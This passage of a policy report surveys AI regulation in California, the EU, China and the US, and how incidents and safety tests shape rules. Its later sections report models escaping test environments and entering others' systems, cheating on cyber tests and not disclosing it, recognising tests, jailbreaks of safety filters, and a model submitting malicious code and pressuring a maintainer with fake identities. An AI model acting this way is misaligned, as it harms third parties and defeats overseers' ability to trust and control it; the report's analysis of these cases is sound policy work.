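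An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the threat depends on judges or Congress. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, none of the three major frontier AI bills introduced in Congress by December 2026 would override stronger state laws.

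### The European Union: experts write the details

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act classified AI systems by intended use. A system for screening job applicants would face strict duties, and a spam filter almost none. General-purpose models did not fit this scheme because they have no single intended use. EU governments began discussing these models that November, when Slovenia, then chairing their negotiations, drafted a text that largely exempted them. The governments' joint position in December 2022 covered the models but left the details for later.

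By then ChatGPT had made the question urgent. In April 2023 more than 50 researchers and organisations urged legislators not to exempt general-purpose AI, arguing that some harms originate with the developer and that firms building on its model cannot fix them. The European Parliament voted in June to impose duties on developers of these models. In November, France, Germany and Italy instead proposed codes of conduct with no penalties at first. The developers Mistral, from France, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany, had lobbied against strict rules.

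Negotiators compromised in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exemptions for open models. Those whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also test the models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the EU's regulator may also consider other criteria, such as how many businesses use a model, and that a panel of independent scientists can alert it to dangerous models below the threshold. This standing panel is close to what Haas meant by experts gaining a lasting place in government.

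The act left open how developers should carry out these duties. The Commission's AI Office therefore appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a Code of Practice. Bengio led one of the drafting groups, and Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the California report, was vice-chair of another. About 1,000 companies, researchers, campaigners and others took part. The experts published three drafts for comment, then a final version in July 2025.

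The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it promise to:

- examine four dangers in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation
- state in advance what level of risk they would accept, and go ahead with a model only if its risks stay within that level
- involve independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified
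- give the AI Office a report on the model before its release
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Signatories to the code commit to hold back a model with unacceptable risks, which goes beyond disclosure, but each developer largely decides what counts as acceptable. The code also keeps independent evaluation, which California had dropped, though in a weaker form. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still obey the act and show its compliance in some other way.

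Developers had special access during the drafting, including their own workshops with the experts. Campaign groups objected to this, and to later drafts that moved dangers such as large-scale discrimination off the list that every developer had to examine. The final list is much closer to the concerns of frontier AI researchers, which may be due to who wrote it as much as to which dangers are greatest.

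The EU later passed a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the strict rules for high-risk uses but not the duties on general-purpose models. These are the main dates as of December 2026.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine the developers of these models |
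| 2 August 2027 | General-purpose models released before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys (originally 2 August 2027) |

Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

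The delay began at the stage where officials turn general terms into detailed requirements. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards for high-risk systems, and the Commission argued that companies could not reasonably comply without them. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies had asked for a broader delay, a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, gave opponents of strict rules expert support. His 2024 report on European competitiveness had criticised the burden of digital regulation, and in September 2025 he called for a pause on the high-risk rules. Specialists worried about AI and specialists worried about economic growth had both advised the Commission, and each group got part of what it wanted.

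### China: binding rules on content, expert frameworks on catastrophe

China acted earlier than the EU or California on some points. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion. By March 2025, regulators had registered 346 services. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with both a visible notice and a marker in the file's data.

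Experts have a clear role in the technical details of China's rules. TC260, a national standards committee that includes researchers and companies, published test requirements in 2024. For example, a service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. These numbers are far more specific than anything in SB 53. But much of the testing concerns political and other content that is illegal in China, so a chatbot could meet the refusal target without anyone learning whether it can help design a pathogen.

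The same committee's AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss such dangers, and its second version, from September 2025, covers loss of human control and AI help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is non-binding official guidance. Chinese experts and officials thus recognise many of the dangers that worry Western researchers, but China's detailed, enforceable rules deal mainly with content, which the government already had the institutions and the political will to control.

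Outsiders can see little of how officials choose between experts' proposals, but the changes to the 2023 rules show some of it. The first draft required companies to ensure that AI-generated content was true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. After companies and legal scholars criticised the draft, officials required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted research that does not offer a service to the public. Experts and industry wanted similar changes, so outsiders cannot tell which group persuaded the regulators.

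### Did experts cause, shape or justify the rules?

Frontier AI was already on California's agenda when Newsom appointed the expert group. Wiener had carried SB 1047 through the legislature by then, though other AI safety experts had helped to start that bill. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act a few days before California's group published its final report. It had no similar state commission, so legislators evidently could write disclosure duties without one. In the EU, too, legislators set the duties on general-purpose models before experts wrote the code.

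The evidence that experts shaped the content is stronger. In California, the sequence of drafts and the borrowed wording link the report to the law. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code had more influence, since they wrote the requirements themselves. China's technical standards are similar, though the government had firmly set their purpose. In all three places, experts had most influence over how to carry out a decision that politicians had already made.

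Some evidence also suggests that the California group served to justify a choice. Newsom had already said that safety protocols "must be adopted", and appointing experts let him reject one bill without appearing to oppose regulation. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) then described the second bill as "commonsense guardrails". But the group also called independent assessment essential, which gave critics a standard for judging the final law, so it is unlikely to have existed only to provide political cover.

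These explanations are hard to separate because they predict much of the same evidence. A governor who learned from the experts and one who wanted political cover would both have signed a milder bill and praised the report. SB 53's findings note that major developers had already begun publishing safety frameworks, so legislators may have chosen disclosure because companies could accept it. In that case, the report would have supplied the wording for a compromise that was likely anyway.

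The cases are not independent either. Bengio and Bommasani took part in both California and the EU, New York copied California, and officials everywhere were watching the same models improve. All three cases also ended in binding rules, so they cannot show how often governments commission advice and then do nothing. The most informative evidence comes from disputes between experts and industry. In California, experts wanted independent assessment, industry objected to audits, and the legislature sided with industry. Illinois adopted audits less than a year later, so a proposal that fails in one state can still prevail in another.

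## Case studies of rules that followed incidents

California, New York and the EU wrote their rules for frontier developers without waiting for an AI catastrophe, but many people who work on AI policy think governments will act decisively only after something has gone badly wrong. If they are right, visible harm should lead to rules sooner than expert agreement does, and to stricter ones. Sexual deepfakes and children's use of chatbots are one test of this, because both have victims whom legislators can meet. The US government's actions in 2026 are a harder test, because they came amid a series of incidents that alarmed specialists but did little visible harm to the public.

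### Kingdon's model of the policy window

The best-known account of how a crisis becomes a law is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Its author, the political scientist John Kingdon, conducted 247 interviews with people in and around the US federal government about health and transport policy. He concluded that three processes run side by side, largely independently of one another:

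- Officials come to see some condition as a problem, because of a statistic, a stream of complaints or a focusing event such as a plane crash.
- Specialists work out proposals, often over many years and with no particular crisis in mind.
- Politics changes through elections, new appointments, pressure from interest groups and shifts in public mood.

A major law becomes likely when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Kingdon called this a policy window and thought most close quickly. People who want a particular law therefore prepare it in advance and wait for a problem to attach it to.

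Kingdon also found that researchers influence the proposals more than the agenda, which politicians largely set. The experts in California and the EU fit this description. Thomas Birkland, who later studied disasters in the United States, found that earthquakes prompted more serious policy discussion than hurricanes. An organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for better earthquake preparation, with no equivalent for hurricanes at the time.

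The model is easy to apply after the fact because almost any new law can be described as a combination of problem, proposal and politics. Cases that lacked one of the three are more informative.

### Sexual deepfakes

Journalists first reported in December 2017 that people were using AI to put women's faces into pornographic videos. In July 2019, Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover such fakes, and other states followed. Congress passed nothing comparable for years, although researchers warned about the problem from the start.

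In October 2023, boys at schools in Texas and New Jersey used AI apps to make nude images of their classmates. The family of one 14-year-old in Texas spent months asking Snapchat to remove the pictures, and succeeded only after Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024 with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The girl, her mother and Melania Trump campaigned for it. The Senate passed the bill unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it on 19 May 2025.

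The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-generated ones, punishable by up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Both are substantive rules. The criminal provision took effect immediately, but platforms had a year to prepare for the removal requirement.

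In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations in January 2026 under existing online safety laws.

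Britain's Parliament had also made it a crime in June 2025 to create such images, but the government had not brought the offence into force. It did so within weeks of the scandal. EU legislators were then negotiating the Digital Omnibus on AI, and they added a ban on AI systems that make such images. The incident had an effect in both places because a suitable law had already been passed or was already being negotiated.

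The US Senate reacted quickly too. On 13 January 2026 it passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people who make or share sexual deepfakes. It had passed an earlier version in July 2024, after fake images of Taylor Swift spread on X, but that version lapsed in the House. By August 2026 the House had not passed the new version either, according to the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of bills kept by the law firm Steptoe.

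### Chatbots used by minors

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son in Florida. He had formed an intense attachment to one of the bots. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025, and the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI in August 2025 over their son's suicide. The following month, parents including Garcia testified in the US Senate.

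New York acted first, through its state budget of May 2025. Since November 2025, operators of companion chatbots there have had to refer users who show signs of suicidal thinking to crisis services, and regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules. It also requires operators to take measures against showing sexual material to users they know are minors, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

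On the day he signed SB 243, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or certain other dangers. Newsom feared that this would amount to a complete ban for minors. Even though children had died this time, he accepted warnings and safety protocols but refused a rule that could keep a product off the market, much as he had done with frontier models.

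Congress has been slower. Steptoe lists several bills on chatbots and children that had not moved past introduction by August 2026. The KIDS Act, a package that passed the House on 29 June, had advanced the furthest. It would require chatbot providers to tell minors clearly that they are using an AI system.

| Harm | Counted from | Binding duty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | First press reports, December 2017 | Virginia's law, July 2019 | 1 year 7 months |
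| Sexual deepfakes | First press reports, December 2017 | Federal crime, May 2025 | 7 years 5 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | School cases, October 2023 | Federal crime, May 2025 | 1 year 7 months |
| Sexual deepfakes | School cases, October 2023 | Platforms must remove images, May 2026 | 2 years 7 months |
| Chatbots and minors | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | New York's law, November 2025 | About 1 year |
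| Chatbots and minors | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | California's law, January 2026 | 1 year 2 months |

How quickly a government appears to act depends largely on the starting date. In March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot. His death led to calls for regulation but to no law on companion chatbots. Measured from that report, New York took more than two and a half years to regulate them. Chatbots appear to be the quicker case when the count starts from a later incident.

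### June 2026: a voluntary order, then a binding one

According to a commentary by the Al Habtoor Research Centre, Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was extraordinarily good at finding software flaws that hackers exploit. The company was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models without restriction.

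The executive order that the White House issued on 2 June concerns this kind of ability, but it does not mention Mythos, any incident or any expert finding. It states only that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". The order's binding parts apply to the government. For example, the federal cybersecurity agency had 30 days to issue compulsory directives on defending civilian agencies' systems. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough to count. The order expressly rules out any licensing requirement for developers. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not lawfully have imposed one this way because the order relies on no statute that would allow it.

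Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an existing statute to send Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

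The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, so outsiders cannot assess the incident behind the year's strictest federal action. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company had told senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. Researchers had reportedly used it to reach the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

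The legal basis was also questionable. The letter relied on a 2018 law on exports of sensitive technology and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown could find no earlier case in which the Commerce Department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The department had also said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the letter struck down.

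On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. The same day, according to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted customers under pressure from the administration, but said this should not become the norm. The government lifted the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* attributes the decision to additional safeguards, while Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

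Commentators with different politics agree with Conner that the voluntary scheme amounts to licensing. They include a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological progress, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), and the progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. But a real licensing law would tell companies which models need approval and what they must show to get it, and in June nobody outside the government knew either.

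### August and September: escaped models and paused training

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed its work, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons. The first was a security incident involving OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The second was preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company was more open about what prompted its decision than the government had been in June.

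According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also introduced automatic monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then stop the training run or test unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that would require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

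By the end of September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had disclosed a testing incident. OpenAI reported other incidents that occurred during evaluations by outside bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute. Nextgov, a government technology publication, said in a headline that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the financial markets regulator and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

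OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company says it now trains frontier models with no live internet connection and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Most of the hour allowed in August was time for people to decide whether to give such an order, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

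No law required either pause. The pauses show that an incident can change a company's conduct within days, whereas legislation takes a year or more. But OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, with OpenAI's pause still in force, its president Greg Brockman and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks in the two-page text:

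- Controls inside the company watch a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also committed to ensuring that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this clause to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it is the clearest response to the summer's incidents in an official text. California's expert group had also called for outside audits, but the state's legislature dropped them.

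The accord creates no legal duty and leaves open whether its measures should one day become law. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Trump did sign a binding executive order that day, but it dealt with vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

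Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form their safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The minimum standards for internal controls, which the auditors would check against, are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them.

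| Date in 2026 | Federal action | Incident or finding behind it | Legally binding on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Order on early access to models | None in the text | No |
| 12–30 June | Export controls on two Anthropic models | Reported way around safeguards; letter unpublished | Yes |
| 26 June | Request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 | No public finding | No |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Clause on hacking follows several disclosures | No |
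| 3 December | Deadlines for safety teams and auditors | Carries out the accord | No |

Of these actions, only the export controls, which lasted 18 days, legally bound a developer. Officials could impose them quickly because Congress had passed the underlying law eight years earlier for other purposes.

### Three proposals in Congress

By 4 December, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

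| Proposal | Main sponsor | What distinguishes it |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | A bipartisan group with one Republican | Puts government evaluators inside companies; makes developers liable when models harm third parties in unintended ways; allows limits on how fast abilities grow |

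All three contain substantive rules and go well beyond the state laws on frontier models. They appeared after the summer's incidents and around the time of the midterm elections, so timing alone cannot show whether the incidents or the elections encouraged the sponsors. The incidents are probably the better explanation for the idea of placing evaluators inside companies, because most of the reported cases happened during testing, before there was a public release for a regulator to review.

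The obstacle is now mainly political, because Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto by Trump. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would not start until 18 months later. If it became law in July 2027, they would start in January 2029, the month Trump's term ends.

The administration has not published its framework for early access to AI models, which makes it harder for legislators to draft their own rules. In September a group of organisations asked it to do so. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that legislators need to see the framework while they are drafting.

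### Crisis as a route to international agreement

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to international rules in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for Chatham House, a British think tank. They consider the rivalry between the United States and China too deep for durable cooperation on AI in normal times, but a crisis might change that by making inaction worse than coordination. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets and the discovery that models are under less human control than people had assumed. Most of the specialists in CFR's survey also expected a serious accident to improve governance.

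To find out when crises lead to lasting rules, Chatham House compares three from other fields, using interviews and published sources.

| Crisis | Scale | International result | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | More than $2 trillion in lost asset value | New capital rules for banks; the Financial Stability Board | All major economies suffered; central banks and finance ministries already had powers |
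| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | Over 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day | Very little, though Britain reformed its own response to cyberattacks | No international body had authority |
| COVID-19 | More than 7 million recorded deaths | An agreement whose key provisions are missing or non-binding | Disputed origins, distrust of experts, a weak World Health Organization |

The deadliest of the three crises led to weak rules, so the amount of harm was not decisive. Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting reform if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, it falls in a field where people trust technical experts, and institutions for coordination already exist. The list is plausible, but the researchers derived it from the same few cases it explains. They also chose those cases to illustrate different kinds of response, so the cases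 can't be used to estimate how often a crisis leads to lasting reform.

The AI incidents of 2026 meet few of these conditions. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the June weakness was. Most frontier developers are in the United States, so other governments could treat a failure as an American problem or an American threat. An AI failure that halted payments worldwide would fit the conditions better, because central banks already have crisis procedures and Chatham House suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's procedures to AI.

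It also recommends negotiating treaties in advance, for governments to bring into force when a crisis comes. Agreeing on definitions and procedures early would save time, and negotiators could leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, for later. But two rivals need enforcement if each is to believe that the other has stopped racing, and governments would have to settle it during the crisis. The approach also depends on a first crisis that is bad enough to change minds and mild enough to recover from.

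### How far harm explains the rules

A binding rule evidently does not require prior harm, as the laws on frontier models show, and harm does not always lead to one. The Belgian death and the fake images of Taylor Swift led to no law of their own, and a summer in which models escaped led only to a voluntary accord.

Statistics are too crude to settle how much harm contributes to regulation. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 AI incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. Over the same period, the number of AI laws passed by US states rose from 49 to 131. Both numbers would have risen anyway as more people used AI. The incident count also relies heavily on news reports, so it partly measures media attention. The figures do show that many of the 2024 incidents led to no state law that year. Even if each of the 131 laws had responded to a different incident, 102 incidents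 would remain.

The cases suggest that identifiable victims mainly help to make rules stricter and win support from both parties. The Take It Down Act forbids conduct outright and passed almost unanimously, while the frontier laws mostly require paperwork. But it also helped that hardly anyone defended sexual deepfakes, that Meta and Snap supported the act, and that removing images costs a platform little. Victims were not enough when a strict rule threatened a whole product, as with the companion chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. The cost of the remedy mattered in the same way for ozone and climate change.

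Rules made under pressure can also be bad ones, partly because a policy window favours whichever proposal is ready, even if it doesn't fit the problem. The June letter was meant to stop foreigners from using two models, but everyone lost access. Although the Take It Down Act was debated for a year, civil liberties groups still warn that its 48-hour deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful images without checking. The act also has no penalty for false complaints. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and included several surveillance powers that the Justice Department had wanted for years. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, a programme the government had based on the act.

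Experts have reason to prepare detailed proposals before anyone asks for them. Britain could respond to Grok within weeks because the relevant offence was already on the statute book, and the three bills in Congress could make a quick response possible after a worse incident. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid*, Arnold and Amdur (2026) argue that Congress should act now rather than leave the matter to the states.

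Incidents also have to become known before they can prompt new rules. The public learned about most of the escapes of 2026 because companies chose to disclose them. After the first escape, Mackenzie Arnold of the research organisation LawAI argued in a published statement that "voluntary reports from AI companies have proven insufficient". Arnold wants compulsory reporting, with power to investigate, before the next major incident. Without such a process rule, regulators and the people who could make stricter rules might never learn about a serious failure inside a company.

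## What safety tests can and cannot establish

Regulators learn about an AI failure through reporting rules after it has happened. Developers and governments run safety evaluations on models to find dangers earlier. The EU's code of practice, the state laws on frontier models and the White House's voluntary scheme all depend on these tests, so they can work only as well as the tests do.

### How a test result becomes a duty

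Drafters of a rule based on safety tests start with a danger, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon. They then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer must take extra precautions. Testers check whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer must either withhold the model or add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous questions.

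Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards for any model that could substantially help people with a basic technical education make weapons of mass destruction. *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* describes a trial in which volunteers drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, with a margin of error of 13 points on each figure. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, although it had not concluded that it had. A law would have to specify in advance whether such safeguards are required when a test result is unclear.

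Governments began to require tests before researchers knew how to carry them out. In *Position*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) compared official texts from the EU, the United States and China with the state of research. They found that nobody knew how to test models both thoroughly and reliably for the risks these texts named, and that for many dangers no test existed. Researchers have since built many more tests, but these also have limits.

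### The main kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test to run. Testers give a model hundreds or thousands of questions and count the correct answers, which makes it easy to compare models. But a set becomes less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%, and the exam no longer distinguishes between the best models.

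Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps to reach a goal. These include "capture-the-flag" exercises, where the model must break into a computer system to find hidden data, and simulations of whole company networks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. According to a summary on the security blog appsecadventures, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises and was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI thinks the attack would take a person 20 hours.

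Red-teamers try to provoke harmful output, for example by disguising a forbidden request. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic report that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a system of filters. None found a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes a model answer all the forbidden questions in the test. Anthropic then put a newer version online, and one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak within a week. The newer version refused harmless questions less often, which may have made it easier to defeat, but the episode still shows that a few months of failed attacks guarantee little about whether later attacks will fail.

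Uplift trials, such as the one with Claude Opus 4, measure how much better people do a task with a model than without it. They come closest to the marginal risk that Bommasani and colleagues want researchers to measure. They are also slow and expensive. Testers cannot ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they have to use a written plan or a harmless laboratory task instead.

### The evaluation gap

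The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, summarises two of the causes the report gives: some test scores are inflated, and some test settings differ materially from the real world.

A test may also measure something only loosely connected to the danger. In *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues asked practical questions about laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. That score does not establish that the model could turn a novice into a capable virologist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a direct test of this, in which researchers randomly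 assigned 153 novices to do laboratory tasks with or without AI models. Only about four of the novices with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with about five (6.6%) of those who had just the internet. The models' exam results had clearly not turned directly into laboratory skill. However, with so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and today's models are much stronger.

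Cheating can inflate test scores. AISI looked for it in five frontier models during cyber tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and that most did not disclose it when asked.

Other scores are too low because testers have not drawn out everything a model can do. AISI varied the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that each model could use in a simulated attack. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) found that raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, without requiring more skill from the person running the model. A tester who sets a low limit would therefore underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve.

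Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is a harder problem because more money does not solve it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the best of the models, scoring 0.83, which means that it would pick out the test from a random pair of one test and one real conversation 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human readers scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than afterwards. When AISI checked whether three Anthropic models would sabotage research, it found no cases, but it warned that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success.

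Testers often have little time before a release. *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, Financial Times, 2025) reports that testers had six months with GPT-4, while some had less than a week with o3. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. But one of GPT-4's testers said that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months, twice as long as the White House scheme allows.

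Models also change after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because it flattered users so heavily, although the company's tests beforehand had looked good. Customers can change models too. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The altered model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a set of unrelated questions, while the original model never did. Anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it in a similar way without telling its developer or a regulator.

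Finally, a model that passes a test once may not pass it again. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Small error rates can produce a drop this large, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try will be right five times in a row only 86% of the time.

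Inconsistency can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on what the test is for. A safeguard has to work every time, so its worst results matter most. An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. Mythos Preview completed the network attack in 30% of its attempts, and at that rate it would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time.

### The UK test incident of July 2026

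In July 2026, a test of AI models' cyber capabilities exposed real people to the danger it was meant to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve cyber exercises. AISI had left the models connected to the internet and switched off their developers' cyber filters to see the most they could do. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

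In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security staff did not notice it until 28 July, when they saw unusual traffic leaving a test system. They stopped every run within an hour.

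AISI had given the models internet access, so they had not broken out of a sealed environment. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, and mistakes in some of the instructions led them to think the exercise had no legitimate solution. Yet Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions in some runs with correct instructions. The figure of 9 runs in 43 (21%) therefore doesn't predict how the model would behave in ordinary use, but it proves that such behaviour is possible.

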